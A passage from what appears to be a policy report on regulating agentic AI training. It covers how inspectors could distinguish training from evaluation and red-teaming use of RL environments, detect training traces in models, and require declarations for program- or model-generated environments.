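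NVIDIA's simulator, described in *Isaac Lab* (2025), stores each scene as a tree of robots, objects and sensors, with their physical properties. It can copy one scene thousands of times to train in parallel, so an inspector can't judge the breadth of the training from the number of running copies. Settings that randomly vary friction, mass or lighting are more useful, because developers use them to prepare a policy for real hardware, where these properties differ from their simulated values.

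Robot-manipulation suites add objects and tasks that involve handling them. The tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, one of the suites used in *VLA-Δ* (2026), include adjusting a bottle, hitting a block with a hammer and hanging up a mug. The policy is often a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. One such model, π₀, adjusted the bottle successfully in 99 percent of attempts but hung up the mug in only 14 percent.

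### Language models that play text games

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained language models to play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game, then gave them eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The average score of one model with 4 billion weights, which had previously only been trained to predict text, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4. Two models that developers had already tuned gained only 1.4 and 2.0 points, so ordinary tuning might also have produced part of the larger gain.

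None of those tests involved agent work, but two studies from 2026 measured it. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen models in one text environment at a time and tested them in others. Two of the environments were TextCraft, where the model crafts Minecraft items, and BabyAI, where it moves around a grid. The table shows how training on each affected scores in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

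| Model | Before training | After TextCraft | After BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 15.30 | 14.46 | 28.36 |
| 7 billion weights | 28.59 | 38.30 | 10.25 |

Training in BabyAI nearly doubled the smaller model's score and cut the larger model's by almost two-thirds. The researchers attribute the drop to the larger model learning to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That doesn't explain why the smaller model improved. Across the study's five environments, training raised scores in unfamiliar environments by an average of only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with 15 to 79 points in the training environment.

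Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained two versions of a Llama model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They found that this training reduced performance in other environments less than training on simulated household chores did, but scores still fell in all five comparisons. In WebShop, the score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 for one version and from 38.3 to 34.0 for the other.

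Training on text games can clearly change how a general model behaves outside the game. The evidence that it makes the model a better agent is weak and inconsistent, though it comes from small models and single environments. The Sokoban result is also a reason not to judge transfer by how realistic an environment looks, since the more realistic household environment did worse.

### SIMA 2 and unfamiliar games

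Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent based on the Gemini language model. It receives the game as video and acts through 96 keyboard keys and a mouse. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning in the training environments (seven commercial games and three research worlds). Each reinforcement-learning task combined a saved game state, a written instruction and a program that checked the result.

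DeepMind then tested SIMA 2 in two games it had kept out of training. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points in both the Viking survival game ASKA and a set of Minecraft tasks. It completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People new to these games completed about 32 percent of the sampled ASKA tasks and 19 percent of the sampled Minecraft tasks.

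This is real transfer, but the comparison can't show how much of it came from reinforcement learning, because SIMA 2 also has a different underlying model. Gemini's general knowledge was not enough by itself, since two Gemini models without the gameplay training succeeded at only 3.2 and 7.0 percent of tasks in the training environments. The training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by about 8 percent on a coding test, 15 percent on mathematics and 20 percent on science. All the unfamiliar environments were games or generated 3D worlds, so it is unknown whether the same training would help with office software or a physical robot.

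An inspector might not recognize this kind of training from the game files. In a further experiment, Gemini invented tasks in the commercial game ASKA and scored recordings of the attempts from 0 to 100. The game itself contained neither the tasks nor the grader.

### Robot models and real hardware

When researchers measure transfer in vision-language-action models, such as the one in Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), they usually measure it from a simulated task to the same task on a real robot. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), reinforcement learning in simulation raised average success on five real tasks from 5.6 to 33.4 percent, and to 42.8 percent with random variation in the simulated conditions.

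Other researchers leave the large model unchanged and use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that corrects its movements. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) reports that this raised real-world success from 42 to 76 percent on five tasks. In *VLaRL* (2026), a similar method helped in all eight combinations of task and model. Even before the correction, one model stacked cups much better in reality than in simulation, so a simulator score is an uncertain guide to what the robot can do.

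A simulator may also have been used for something other than reinforcement learning. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) used simulation to produce about 800 demonstrations per task for a model to imitate. The model succeeded in 35 percent of trials on a real robot.

### Four ways to draw the line

A regulator could base an exemption on what actions the agent can take, which model training starts from, how broad the environments are, or how well the learned skills transfer outside them. The entries below are judgments, not an established classification.

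| System | General-purpose actions | Starts from a general language model | Broad set of environments | Measured transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go player | No | No | No | None |
| Walking controller | No | No | No | Same skill on real robots |
| Language model trained on Kuhn poker | No | Yes | No | Mathematics and reasoning |
| SIMA 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Slight, to new games |
| SIMA 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | New games |
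| Vision-language-action robot model | No | Yes | Varies | Same tasks on real robots |

*The action space* separates a Go-playing system, which chooses a point on the board, from SIMA 2, which uses a keyboard and mouse that would work equally well on a spreadsheet. But a test based on action space would exempt the poker-trained language model, because poker allows only a few moves. It also fits robots poorly, because motor commands that look specialized could move an arm through almost any manual job.

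*The starting model* sorts most cases sensibly, but it would miss SIMA 1, which learned its language from scratch yet could follow hundreds of simple instructions across many games. The corrective robot policies are another gap, because a developer could truthfully declare that reinforcement learning had never changed the general model. The rule would have to cover the whole system that acts, including any general model inside it.

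*Breadth* is misleading if the inspector only counts environments. LocoMuJoCo's 16 bodies are all for studying movement, while poker alone produced most of the reasoning gain in SPIRAL. Counting kinds of work would be better, but it would still exempt the poker case, because poker is only one kind.

*Transfer* comes closest to the regime's purpose if it means transfer to other kinds of work. Zakka and colleagues' cube-lifting policy succeeded in all 12 trials on a real arm, but it can only lift a cube. Measuring transfer to other work requires the trained model, and the WebShop scores show that the same environment can help one model and harm another. An inspector could use transfer tests to check an exemption afterwards, but couldn't grant one from the environment's files.

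### Exempt the domain, or examine the learner?

A domain exemption for games and robotics would be simple to apply and would protect a lot of ordinary research. Zakka and colleagues describe robot training as a cycle of writing a reward, training a policy and seeing what the robot does. Their four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground within five minutes on two consumer graphics cards, so declaring every revised environment could easily take longer than the training. Al-Hafez and colleagues ran 715 experiments for their paper, and their muscle-driven skeletons are also useful for studying human movement. A broad rule against agentic environments would burden this work without preventing anyone from building a general agent.

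Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give some support for treating such systems separately. They argue that highly specialized agents may cause serious problems in their own field but are unlikely to cause them across many sectors. They also want stricter oversight of systems that act physically, so a robot exempt from the tool-only regime would still need safety rules.

A domain exemption would wrongly cover SIMA 2. It would also encourage relabeling, since a developer could present an office simulator for filing expense reports as a game.

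A rule based on the learner would avoid both problems but would cover many robot models. If it banned their training, robotics would lose a method that has substantially improved success on real hardware, and the loss would grow as more robots relied on general models. If it required only a declaration, the burden would be mostly paperwork. Wrongly exempting a general agent could be more serious, because its training environments would never appear in the inventory.

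A reasonable compromise would exempt an environment from declaration only if the system trained in it contains no general language model and its actions are specific to one game or type of machine. Go-playing systems and walking controllers would qualify. The poker-trained model, both SIMA agents and the vision-language-action robots would have to be declared, but that wouldn't make them illegal. The regulator could still permit a robot model that does a limited range of physical jobs.

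The inspector would need the training code or run configuration to see which model was learning. The simulation speed recorded in training logs can also help. LocoMuJoCo can simulate up to 730,000 steps per second on one consumer graphics card, far too fast for a large language model to write a reply at each step. Speeds like that would support a developer's claim that the learner was a small, specialized controller. Slow speeds would be weak evidence that it was a language model, because detailed physics and camera images also take time to compute.

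## Telling training use from evaluation and red-teaming use

An inspector who finds an agentic environment next to a general language model can't conclude that the model was trained in it. Developers can use the same package to train a model, measure its abilities, look for ways to make it misbehave (red-teaming), or collect transcripts for another model to imitate. Prime Intellect writes in its Environments Hub documentation that reinforcement-learning environments and agent evaluations are "basically the same thing", because both combine a dataset, a harness and scoring rules.

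Most demand for environments seems to be for training. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that there were perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for reinforcement learning as for benchmarks. An inspector could therefore start by assuming that an AI developer bought an environment for training. But the figure is one person's estimate, and it doesn't apply to organizations that only test models.

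### Terminal-Bench 2 and the collections that share its format

Terminal-Bench 2 is a widely used benchmark that tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each task is a folder with an instruction, the files for building a container, a reference solution and a set of tests that write a number to a reward file. According to Harbor, any program that supports this format can run the tasks.

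*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced the release of the benchmark together with the Harbor software. Developers had told Merrill and Shaw that they wanted to improve their agents as well as test them, so Harbor included ways to collect rollouts for reinforcement learning and for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.

Much larger training collections use the same format. Prime Intellect lists TMax (14,600 tasks) and Terminal-Lego (about 13,800), and scores both the same way as Terminal-Bench 2. *ECHO* (2026) also exported its generated training tasks in Harbor's format and ran the training rollouts with Harbor.

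The number of tasks is a better clue than the format. Jiaxin Zhang explains in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) that a benchmark needs a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, while reinforcement learning needs far more. But a developer can also train on a small benchmark. Thinking Machines Lab's *Harbor RL* gives one command for training on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and another for evaluating on them.

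| Setting | Training command | Evaluation command |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench tasks | The same 89 | The same 89 |
| Model | Kimi K2.6 | A saved checkpoint |
| Attempts per task | 4 in each group | 1 in the published results |
| Learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) | 0.00001 | None |
| Size of the added weights that training adjusts | 32 | None |

An inspector with only the task folders could not tell which command the developer had run.

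A collection of environments can also be much larger than the part used in training. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, started with 47,678 public terminal environments and kept only 127 after checking quality and difficulty. Someone who found the full download and assumed all of it was used in training would overestimate by several hundredfold how many of the environments were used.

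Training by imitation is even harder to recognize. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) converted existing maths, coding and software-repair prompts to the Terminal-Bench layout and also generated new tasks. They had agents attempt the tasks and trained Qwen3 models on the transcripts. The largest model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4 to 27.4 percent. The converted tasks had no tests, so an inspector who searched for graders would have missed material used to train an agent.

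### Inspect and its sandboxes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has good reason to own agentic environments. In *Inspect*, its free evaluation framework, an evaluation has a dataset, a "solver" that runs the model, and a scorer. The solver can be a full agent, and then these parts correspond closely to a taskset, a harness and a grader.

Evaluation sandboxes also look like those used for training. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* describes a set-up in which every task gets its own sandbox. The example containers start with a command that makes them wait indefinitely, like the date library's container. The framework runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. For a cybersecurity test, an evaluator can add a second container for the model to attack, named "victim" in the documentation's example. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* shows how to run Harbor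 tasks in Inspect, with each task's test script as the scorer, so an evaluator and a developer could have the same Terminal-Bench folders on disk.

This kind of possession is common. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute has helped its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxes. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists add-ons that red-teamers could use to test cyberattack skills and invent scenarios that probe a model's behavior.

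An evaluator can offer some evidence that it isn't training a model. The evaluation framework Inspect saves a log of each evaluation by default, so an inspector could check whether the logs account for all the sandboxes the evaluator started. The evaluator may also have access to a model only through its developer's online service and be unable to change its weights, but it could still save the transcripts and train a different model on them.

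### Why a ban on possession would backfire

A tool-only regime has to find out whether a model sold as a tool can work as a capable agent, and the direct way is to give the model a sandbox, some tools and a long task. Reading the training files is not enough, because even text-only training slightly raised software-repair scores in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. If the regime banned possession of agentic environments, it would lose the test it needs to detect violations. Testing without a sandbox would be worse, because the model's commands could damage real systems.

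Some tests also require training. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve it at biology tasks with a web browser and at cybersecurity challenges in a coding environment. The resulting models performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI did not release the weights of the versions trained for these tests.

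A developer who planned to publish a tool's weights might need a similar experiment to learn how easily a buyer could turn the tool into an agent. The experiment would involve the training that a tool-only regime forbids, so an exemption only for "evaluation without training" would be too narrow. The regime could allow the experiment under a permit that requires the developer to register the resulting weights and then delete them or lock them away.

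### Evidence that a model learned from its attempts

A connection to weight updates is the strongest evidence of training. An inspector could look for a learning rate in the run's settings, a series of saved weights, and records of new weights going from the training program to the machines that run the model. An identifier for the weights behind every rollout would also help, because an evaluation normally uses one version throughout, while training goes through hundreds.

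However, the connection may be indirect, because a developer can store transcripts from an apparent evaluation and train a model to imitate them months later, when the sandboxes no longer exist. The inspector therefore has to trace where the transcripts went. Even proof that weights changed does not establish whether the developer was building a product or testing a risk, as the gpt-oss experiment shows.

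*Many attempts per task* suggest training with a method like GRPO. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on the TMax collection for 500 updates, each using 8 tasks with 32 attempts per task. That makes 128,000 rollouts, not counting those the researchers discarded. Three attempts at all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would take only 267 rollouts. But training, evaluation and red-teaming can use similar numbers of attempts per task.

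| Purpose | Who ran it | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thinking Machines Lab's example | 4 |
| Training | Fan and colleagues | 8 |
| Training | Ivison and colleagues | 32 |
| Measuring how hard tasks are | Fan and colleagues | 8 |
| Measuring how hard tasks are | Ivison and colleagues | 8 |
| Evaluation | Ivison and colleagues | 3 |
| Evaluation | Fan and colleagues | 5 |
| Checking a benchmark for faults | OpenAI, on SWE-bench Verified | 64 |

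Eight attempts could come from either training or a difficulty check. Fan and colleagues ran difficulty checks with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, other companies' models whose weights they could not change. The total number of rollouts and the number of weight versions would together be more informative. For example, 128,000 rollouts spread over 500 versions would be very hard to explain as an evaluation.

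Reward records don't by themselves show that a developer was training a model. Harbor's tests produce a reward file whether or not anyone is training, and Inspect's logs contain scores too. Records of the advantages computed by GRPO are better evidence, because those values have little use outside training. A lack of reward records doesn't rule out training either, since Pi and colleagues trained on transcripts from tasks that had no grader.

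*Sealed task sets* can support a claim that particular tasks were used only for testing. A developer could give an outside body the tasks' hashes before training starts, and the inspector could later look for those tasks in the training logs. The date of the hashes matters because test tasks may look just like training tasks. In the *ECHO* experiment, the 100 held-out tasks came from the same collection as the rest, so the inspector could tell them apart only with a record of the split. Hashes don't prevent a developer from training on the tasks. To prevent that, someone else would have to keep the contents secret, which is impossible for Terminal-Bench 2 because anyone can download it.

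Even when an evaluation set is kept secret, training tasks may closely resemble the tasks in it. Ivison and colleagues searched their training tasks for runs of 13 words or word fragments that also appeared in two terminal benchmarks, and found no sign of overlap. This search would catch copied instructions but could miss reworded tasks. Zhang notes that developers of training environments rarely measure similarity of meaning. Keeping some tasks secret also doesn't rule out that the developer trained an agent on thousands of others.

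### Looking for traces in the model

If the logs are missing, an inspector might test the model for signs that it trained on a particular task. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing methods performed close to random guessing when the training was reinforcement learning. Those methods mostly look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability, but reinforcement learning rewards successful answers, which need not match any stored text.

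Their alternative has the model solve a problem, then shows it its answer and asks for a different solution. The researchers measure how uncertain the model is at each token of both answers. If the two patterns of uncertainty are very similar, the model may have settled on one approach because training rewarded that approach. The method scored up to 30 percent higher than older ones on a standard measure of detection, but the researchers tested it only on mathematics and logic problems.

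Later results suggest that imitation is easier to detect than reinforcement learning. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes an experiment that hid 64 known problems among 640 reinforcement-learning prompts. Reinforcement learning on the known problems left a far weaker trace than supervised fine-tuning did. *LaRA* (2026) proposes looking for traces in the model's internal layers, which would require access to the weights. These methods cannot yet show whether a model trained on a particular terminal task, so the inspector would still depend mainly on the developer's records.

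### Three rules for evaluation environments

No regulator has adopted an exemption for evaluation environments. The simplest exemption would be *declaration by purpose*, in which developers label each environment as training, evaluation or red-teaming. This would put little burden on developers and leave ordinary research alone. But like the dataset labels in NVIDIA's manifest, the labels would record only an intended use. It would be better to declare each run instead. The developer would state the run's purpose, identify the weights before and after it, and say what happened to the transcripts. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with the logs.

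*Licensing evaluators* would be stricter. Only approved organizations could hold agentic environments, so possession by anyone else would be a violation. This would make inspections easier, but it would be hard to enforce for public downloads like Terminal-Bench. It would also shut out unlicensed academics and stop developers from testing models during development. A developer could license an internal test team instead, as long as the team's computers had no way to update the weights and its transcripts stayed out of the training data, but the testing would be less independent.

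Under the third rule, an outside body would keep the evaluation sets, run the tests and report the results. OpenAI has already cooperated in a similar way with the nonprofit SecureBio on outside biology tests for gpt-oss, although OpenAI took part in running them. If the developer hosted the model, the tests would be hard to keep secret, because the developer could record the prompts as they passed through its computers. Running the model on the outside body's machines would solve this, but the developer would have to hand over the weights. The outside body would also need to replace tasks as they leaked or became too easy.

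Requiring developers to declare each run seems the best general rule, because it regulates how they use environments without banning public files. An outside body could keep a smaller set of secret tests for deciding whether a model is a tool or an agent. Licenses would make most sense for experiments like the one on gpt-oss, in which the evaluator deliberately trains a more dangerous model.

### Evaluation scores can also guide development

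One objection to all three rules is that an evaluation can improve a system without updating any weights. Ivison and colleagues tested their models every 100 updates and reported results for the version with the highest score on a 100-task benchmark called Terminal-Bench Lite. Wallace and colleagues used a separate set of cybersecurity challenges to decide when to stop training. In both cases, the scores helped determine which weights the researchers kept, even though the models learned nothing directly from the test tasks.

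Developers can also use scores to improve the harness. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) divides Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks into 36 for development and 53 for a final test. AI agents repeatedly revise a terminal agent built around GPT-5.5, guided only by the development tasks. A better harness could make the whole system more capable without changing GPT-5.5's weights, so a search for weight updates would find nothing.

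The objection is correct that evaluation can influence development, but if the regime treated every test as training, it would again be unable to measure agents without breaking its own rule. A single test also has limited influence, because choosing the best of five saved versions of a model can't give it an ability that none of the five has. Repeated choices matter more, because a developer could use hundreds of scores to select training data, settings and harnesses that favor agents.

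A regulator could require developers to declare when they use agentic scores to choose between versions of a model, and to keep a record of every version tested. For the secret tests, the outside body could limit the number of attempts and report only whether a model passed a threshold. Developers would then lose detailed feedback that helps them fix safety problems, so the body might have to give them fuller results when a model fails.

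## Environments written by programs and models

Developers can produce environments in bulk by writing a program that generates a new task whenever training needs one, or by having a language model write the tools, databases, tasks and graders. Both methods make it harder to decide what an inventory should list, because the tasks may number in the thousands, disappear after use, or not exist until training has started.

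### Programs that draw tasks from a seed

The older method uses a fixed program and a *seed*, a number that determines all of the program's apparently random choices. Game researchers used it before language models became common. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. In the usual test, described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a system trains on 200 or 500 levels and then plays levels drawn from the full range.

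Developers now use the same method for language models. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) presents more than 100 programs that generate and grade problems in algebra, logic, geometry and other subjects. Settings such as word length or graph size control the difficulty.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such programs by hand for *RLVE*. Each program starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one whenever the model solves 90 percent of the problems at the hardest level in use. Training a small model on all 400 programs raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead raised it by 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computing. *TRON* (2026) uses a similar method for visual puzzles.

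Problems like these mostly call for one answer, so even an unlimited supply of them doesn't meet the threshold for an agentic environment. But a seeded program can just as easily fill a database for an agent to work on, so the inspector has to look at what the program builds.

### EnvScaler: a dollar per environment

A language model that writes an environment can invent the tools and rules as well as the details of each task. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part system that does this.

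The first part builds the environment. A model reads existing collections of tasks, works out what kind of system each task would need, and discards near-duplicates. It then plans the data, rules and tools, and writes them as a Python program. To test the program, one model calls the tools, sometimes with deliberate mistakes, while another reads the code and checks what changed. The system discards any environment that passes fewer than 85 of 100 such checks.

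The second part fills the environment's database and writes a task to suit the data. It splits the task into a checklist and writes a short test for each item. The reward is the share of tests that the final state of the database passes.

The researchers generated 191 environments, averaging about 19 tools each, and about 7,000 tasks. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate a larger model in 140 of the environments, then used reinforcement learning in the other 51. The table gives the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on three tests of tool use.

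| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | 28.88 | 37.00 | 41.88 |
| Tau-Bench | 38.19 | 41.35 | 44.81 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.00 | 71.67 | 72.50 |

Imitation produced most of the gain on two of the three tests. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained a smaller model once on the half of the environments most similar to those in the first test and once on the least similar half. The overall scores differed little, so an inspector shouldn't dismiss an invented environment just because it looks unlike the systems an agent would later use.

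Generation cost about $1 per environment and 6 cents per task, so the whole collection would have cost roughly $640, which is within the range that Barber and Denain report for a single commissioned task. The comparison overstates EnvScaler's advantage because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, its environments may differ from real systems in their business rules and don't imitate delays or network faults. Even so, a developer can add thousands of agentic tasks for very little money.

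### DeepSeek's invented environments

DeepSeek used this kind of generation for a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an agent receives a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It collects or invents data, stores it in a database, and writes tools to look it up. Next, it writes a simple task, a solution and a grader. The solution may reach the database only through the tools, and the agent revises its work until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary.

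One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and within spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A plan that meets these requirements is hard to find but easy to check.

DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, a small part of the agent training that the report lists.

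| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real tools | Model-written |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real tools | From existing sources |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real tools | From existing sources |
| General | 4,417 | Model-written | Model-written |

The general tasks make up only about 5 percent of the total, but when DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning on them alone, its scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use. Reinforcement learning on search and code alone did not improve those scores. An inspector who read only the largest entries in an inventory could therefore miss the tasks that seem to have done most to broaden the model's abilities.

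*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model to write better tasks by rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness. Other agents attempt each new coding task, one inspects it for faults, and another repairs it. DeepSeek audits tasks again when it reuses them in a new training run. It attributes essentially all the gains from this stage of training to better data and environments, and none to new training algorithms.

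### General Agent, from first task to training run

Prime Intellect published a more detailed account of model-written environments in May 2026, when it released General Agent, the collection that contains the spa-booking task examined earlier. One agent, the synthesizer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. The synthesizer works in a sandbox and follows written instructions that set out the task format and the following procedure.

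1. **Design.** Choose a new subject, then design a database and the tools that read and change it.
2. **Seed task.** Write the simplest useful task, with a grader and a reference solution, and check that they work together. (Here "seed" means a first task, not a random number.)
3. **Gate.** Have the solver attempt the task 20 times. Accept the task if the solver succeeds at least 80 percent of the time, and otherwise revise it.
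4. **Evolve.** Write up to four harder versions, each with its own target range. The third of these, for example, should have a success rate of 20 to 40 percent.
5. **Final check.** Confirm that the family of tasks uses at least five of nine ways to add difficulty, such as budget limits, irrelevant tools and misspelled requests.

Prime Intellect ran more than 1,000 synthesizers in parallel for several days with hardly any supervision. The synthesizers used the open model GLM-5.1, and the solver was GPT-5-mini. The run produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains, with 8,159 different tools. The table gives averages for each difficulty tier.

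| Tier | GPT-5-mini success | GLM-5.1 success | Tools | Steps in reference solution | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | 93% | 96% | 6.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| t1 | 76% | 93% | 9.0 | 8.7 | 23 |
| t2 | 60% | 90% | 11.4 | 13.3 | 240 |
| t3 | 41% | 86% | 13.4 | 17.2 | 323 |
| t4 | 25% | 79% | 14.9 | 20.5 | 437 |

Because of the gate, a task's difficulty is poor evidence of which model a developer meant to train. GPT-5-mini's results on these tasks span the whole range because the synthesizers tuned the tasks to that model, but GLM-5.1 solves most of the hardest ones. Prime Intellect concludes that GLM-5.1 would learn little more from the collection.

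A weaker model had much more to learn from it. In Prime Intellect's training run, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average reward rose from 30 percent to about 70 percent over 200 steps, with most of the gain in the first 100, and its rollouts became three times as long. These results are from the training tasks, so they don't show how well the skills carry over to other work.

A second experiment gives better evidence of that. The company took a different 30-billion-parameter model, which had only been trained to predict text, and trained it to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's conversations from the collection. Its score rose from 18.9 to 52.3 percent on a test of function calling, and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent on a test with real MCP servers. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the format of a tool call, since the model started near zero on the second test.

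Making the tasks also took more rollouts than training on them. Testing the accepted tasks 20 times each took about 90,000 rollouts, excluding rejected versions, and the company collected at least 200,000 more from GLM-5.1 to measure difficulty. The reinforcement-learning run used 512 rollouts per step, or about 102,000 in total. An inspector who only counted rollouts could mistake the preparation for training, although it changed no model's weights.

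### What this does to a list

Programs and models can generate many environments with little effort, and many are variations on one another. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* explains how Meituan built its tool-using environments. A program turns a description of a field into a network of more than 60 connected tools. Each environment consists of at least 20 tools from one network, with its own data and a single task. Meituan could accurately describe the result as thousands of environments or as some twenty networks.

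*ProgAgent* (2026) has a model write scripts that fill each of 215 environments at four sizes, which makes 860 versions but only 215 sets of tools. With one harness, a DeepSeek model solved 95 percent of tasks at least once in eight attempts in the smallest versions and 42 percent in the largest. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) makes new coding tasks by rewriting existing environments, adding faults to them or making them harder. The largest public collection of generated environments may be *SynthTools* (2025), with 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments, though a language model imitates those tools instead of running them as code.

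*Problems may exist only briefly.* A seeded program can generate a problem and grade the answers without saving anything. Zeng and colleagues' training method also discards problems on which every attempt earned the same reward, so a list of all the problems generated would include some that never changed the model.

*Developers may also create entries during training*, after they have filed a declaration. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes two research systems that do this. After each round of training, Agent-World identifies the environments where the model is weakest and writes new tasks for them. GenEnv trains a task writer alongside the agent and rewards the task writer for tasks that the agent solves about half the time. General Agent's tasks were complete before training began, though Prime Intellect has said it hopes to generate them during training later.

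### Replaying a seed

An inspector can use a seeded program to recreate tasks that nobody saved. The invented program below writes booking tasks. In it, "mod 100" means keeping only the last two digits.

```
x = seed
repeat for each task:
    x = (21 × x + 7) mod 100
    customer = x
    x = (21 × x + 7) mod 100
    service = x
    prompt: "Book service [service] for customer [customer]."
    grader: 1 if the database contains that booking, otherwise 0
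```

With the seed 42, the first calculation is 21 × 42 + 7 = 889, so the customer is number 89. The next is 21 × 89 + 7 = 1,876, which gives service 76. The second task books service 70 for customer 3. Anyone who runs the program with that seed gets the same tasks and graders in the same order. Because the program keeps only two digits, it starts repeating after 50 tasks. A version that kept more digits could generate millions of different tasks, and a developer could declare them all by handing over a few lines of code and the seed.

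The version matters as much as the seed. If a later version added 8 instead of 7, the first task would become service 98 for customer 90. Versions matter in real libraries too. An example in the instructions for *reasoning-gym*, which Stojanovski and colleagues released, generates ten problems about counting legs with `create_dataset('leg_counting', size=10, seed=42)`. According to the instructions, the packaged version may be a few days behind the latest code.

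When difficulty depends on the model's performance, the developer would have to record the level of each problem as well as the seed, which adds very little to the log. In Zeng and colleagues' method, two models that started from the same seed would soon receive different problems, because the better one would reach the harder levels sooner.

Replaying a language model is much harder. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and turning that randomness off often doesn't make the output repeatable. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The main reason, according to a passage Willison quotes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand.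 Batch size slightly changes the arithmetic, which can change one word and then everything after it.

Thinking Machines Lab also showed that modified software can fix this, making all 1,000 answers identical. But an inspector who wanted to regenerate General Agent would also need the same models, every instruction and every reply from the sandboxes. DeepSeek's agent also uses information from web pages, which change.

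The gate adds more randomness. Suppose a task's true success rate is 50 percent and the target range is 40 to 60 percent. Twenty attempts will produce between 8 and 12 successes only about 74 percent of the time, so the gate would reject this suitable task in about one run out of four. A second run of the whole process would therefore keep a different set of tasks even if the synthesizers wrote the same ones.

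In practice, the developer has to store what the model wrote. The stored tools and graders are usually ordinary programs that an inspector can run. Developers also have a reason to keep them, because they can reuse the tasks for later models. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes turning recent changes to GitHub projects into a large collection of software tasks and storing every environment as a reusable container image.

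### Three ways to declare generated environments

A regulator could ask developers to declare the generator, the tasks it produced, or limits on what it may produce. No regulator has adopted any of these rules for environments. The table compares how they would work.

| What the developer declares | Seeded program | Model-written before training | Model-written during training |
|---|---|---|---|
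| Generator, version and seeds | Recreates every task, if difficulty levels are included | Explains how the tasks arose but can't recreate them | The same, and the generator itself may change |
| Hash of every task | Works, but adds little to the seeds | Works if the developer keeps the tasks | Works if the training program saves each task before using it |
| Limits on what the generator may produce | Often provable from the code | Testable on the finished tasks | Needs an automatic check on each new task |

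*Declaring the generator* is the shortest option and the best one for seeded programs. For a model-written collection, the declaration would have to list the models that wrote and tested the tasks, their instructions, the source material and the rules for accepting a task. The inspector would learn what the developer was trying to produce, which is useful, but couldn't tell whether a particular task was in the collection.

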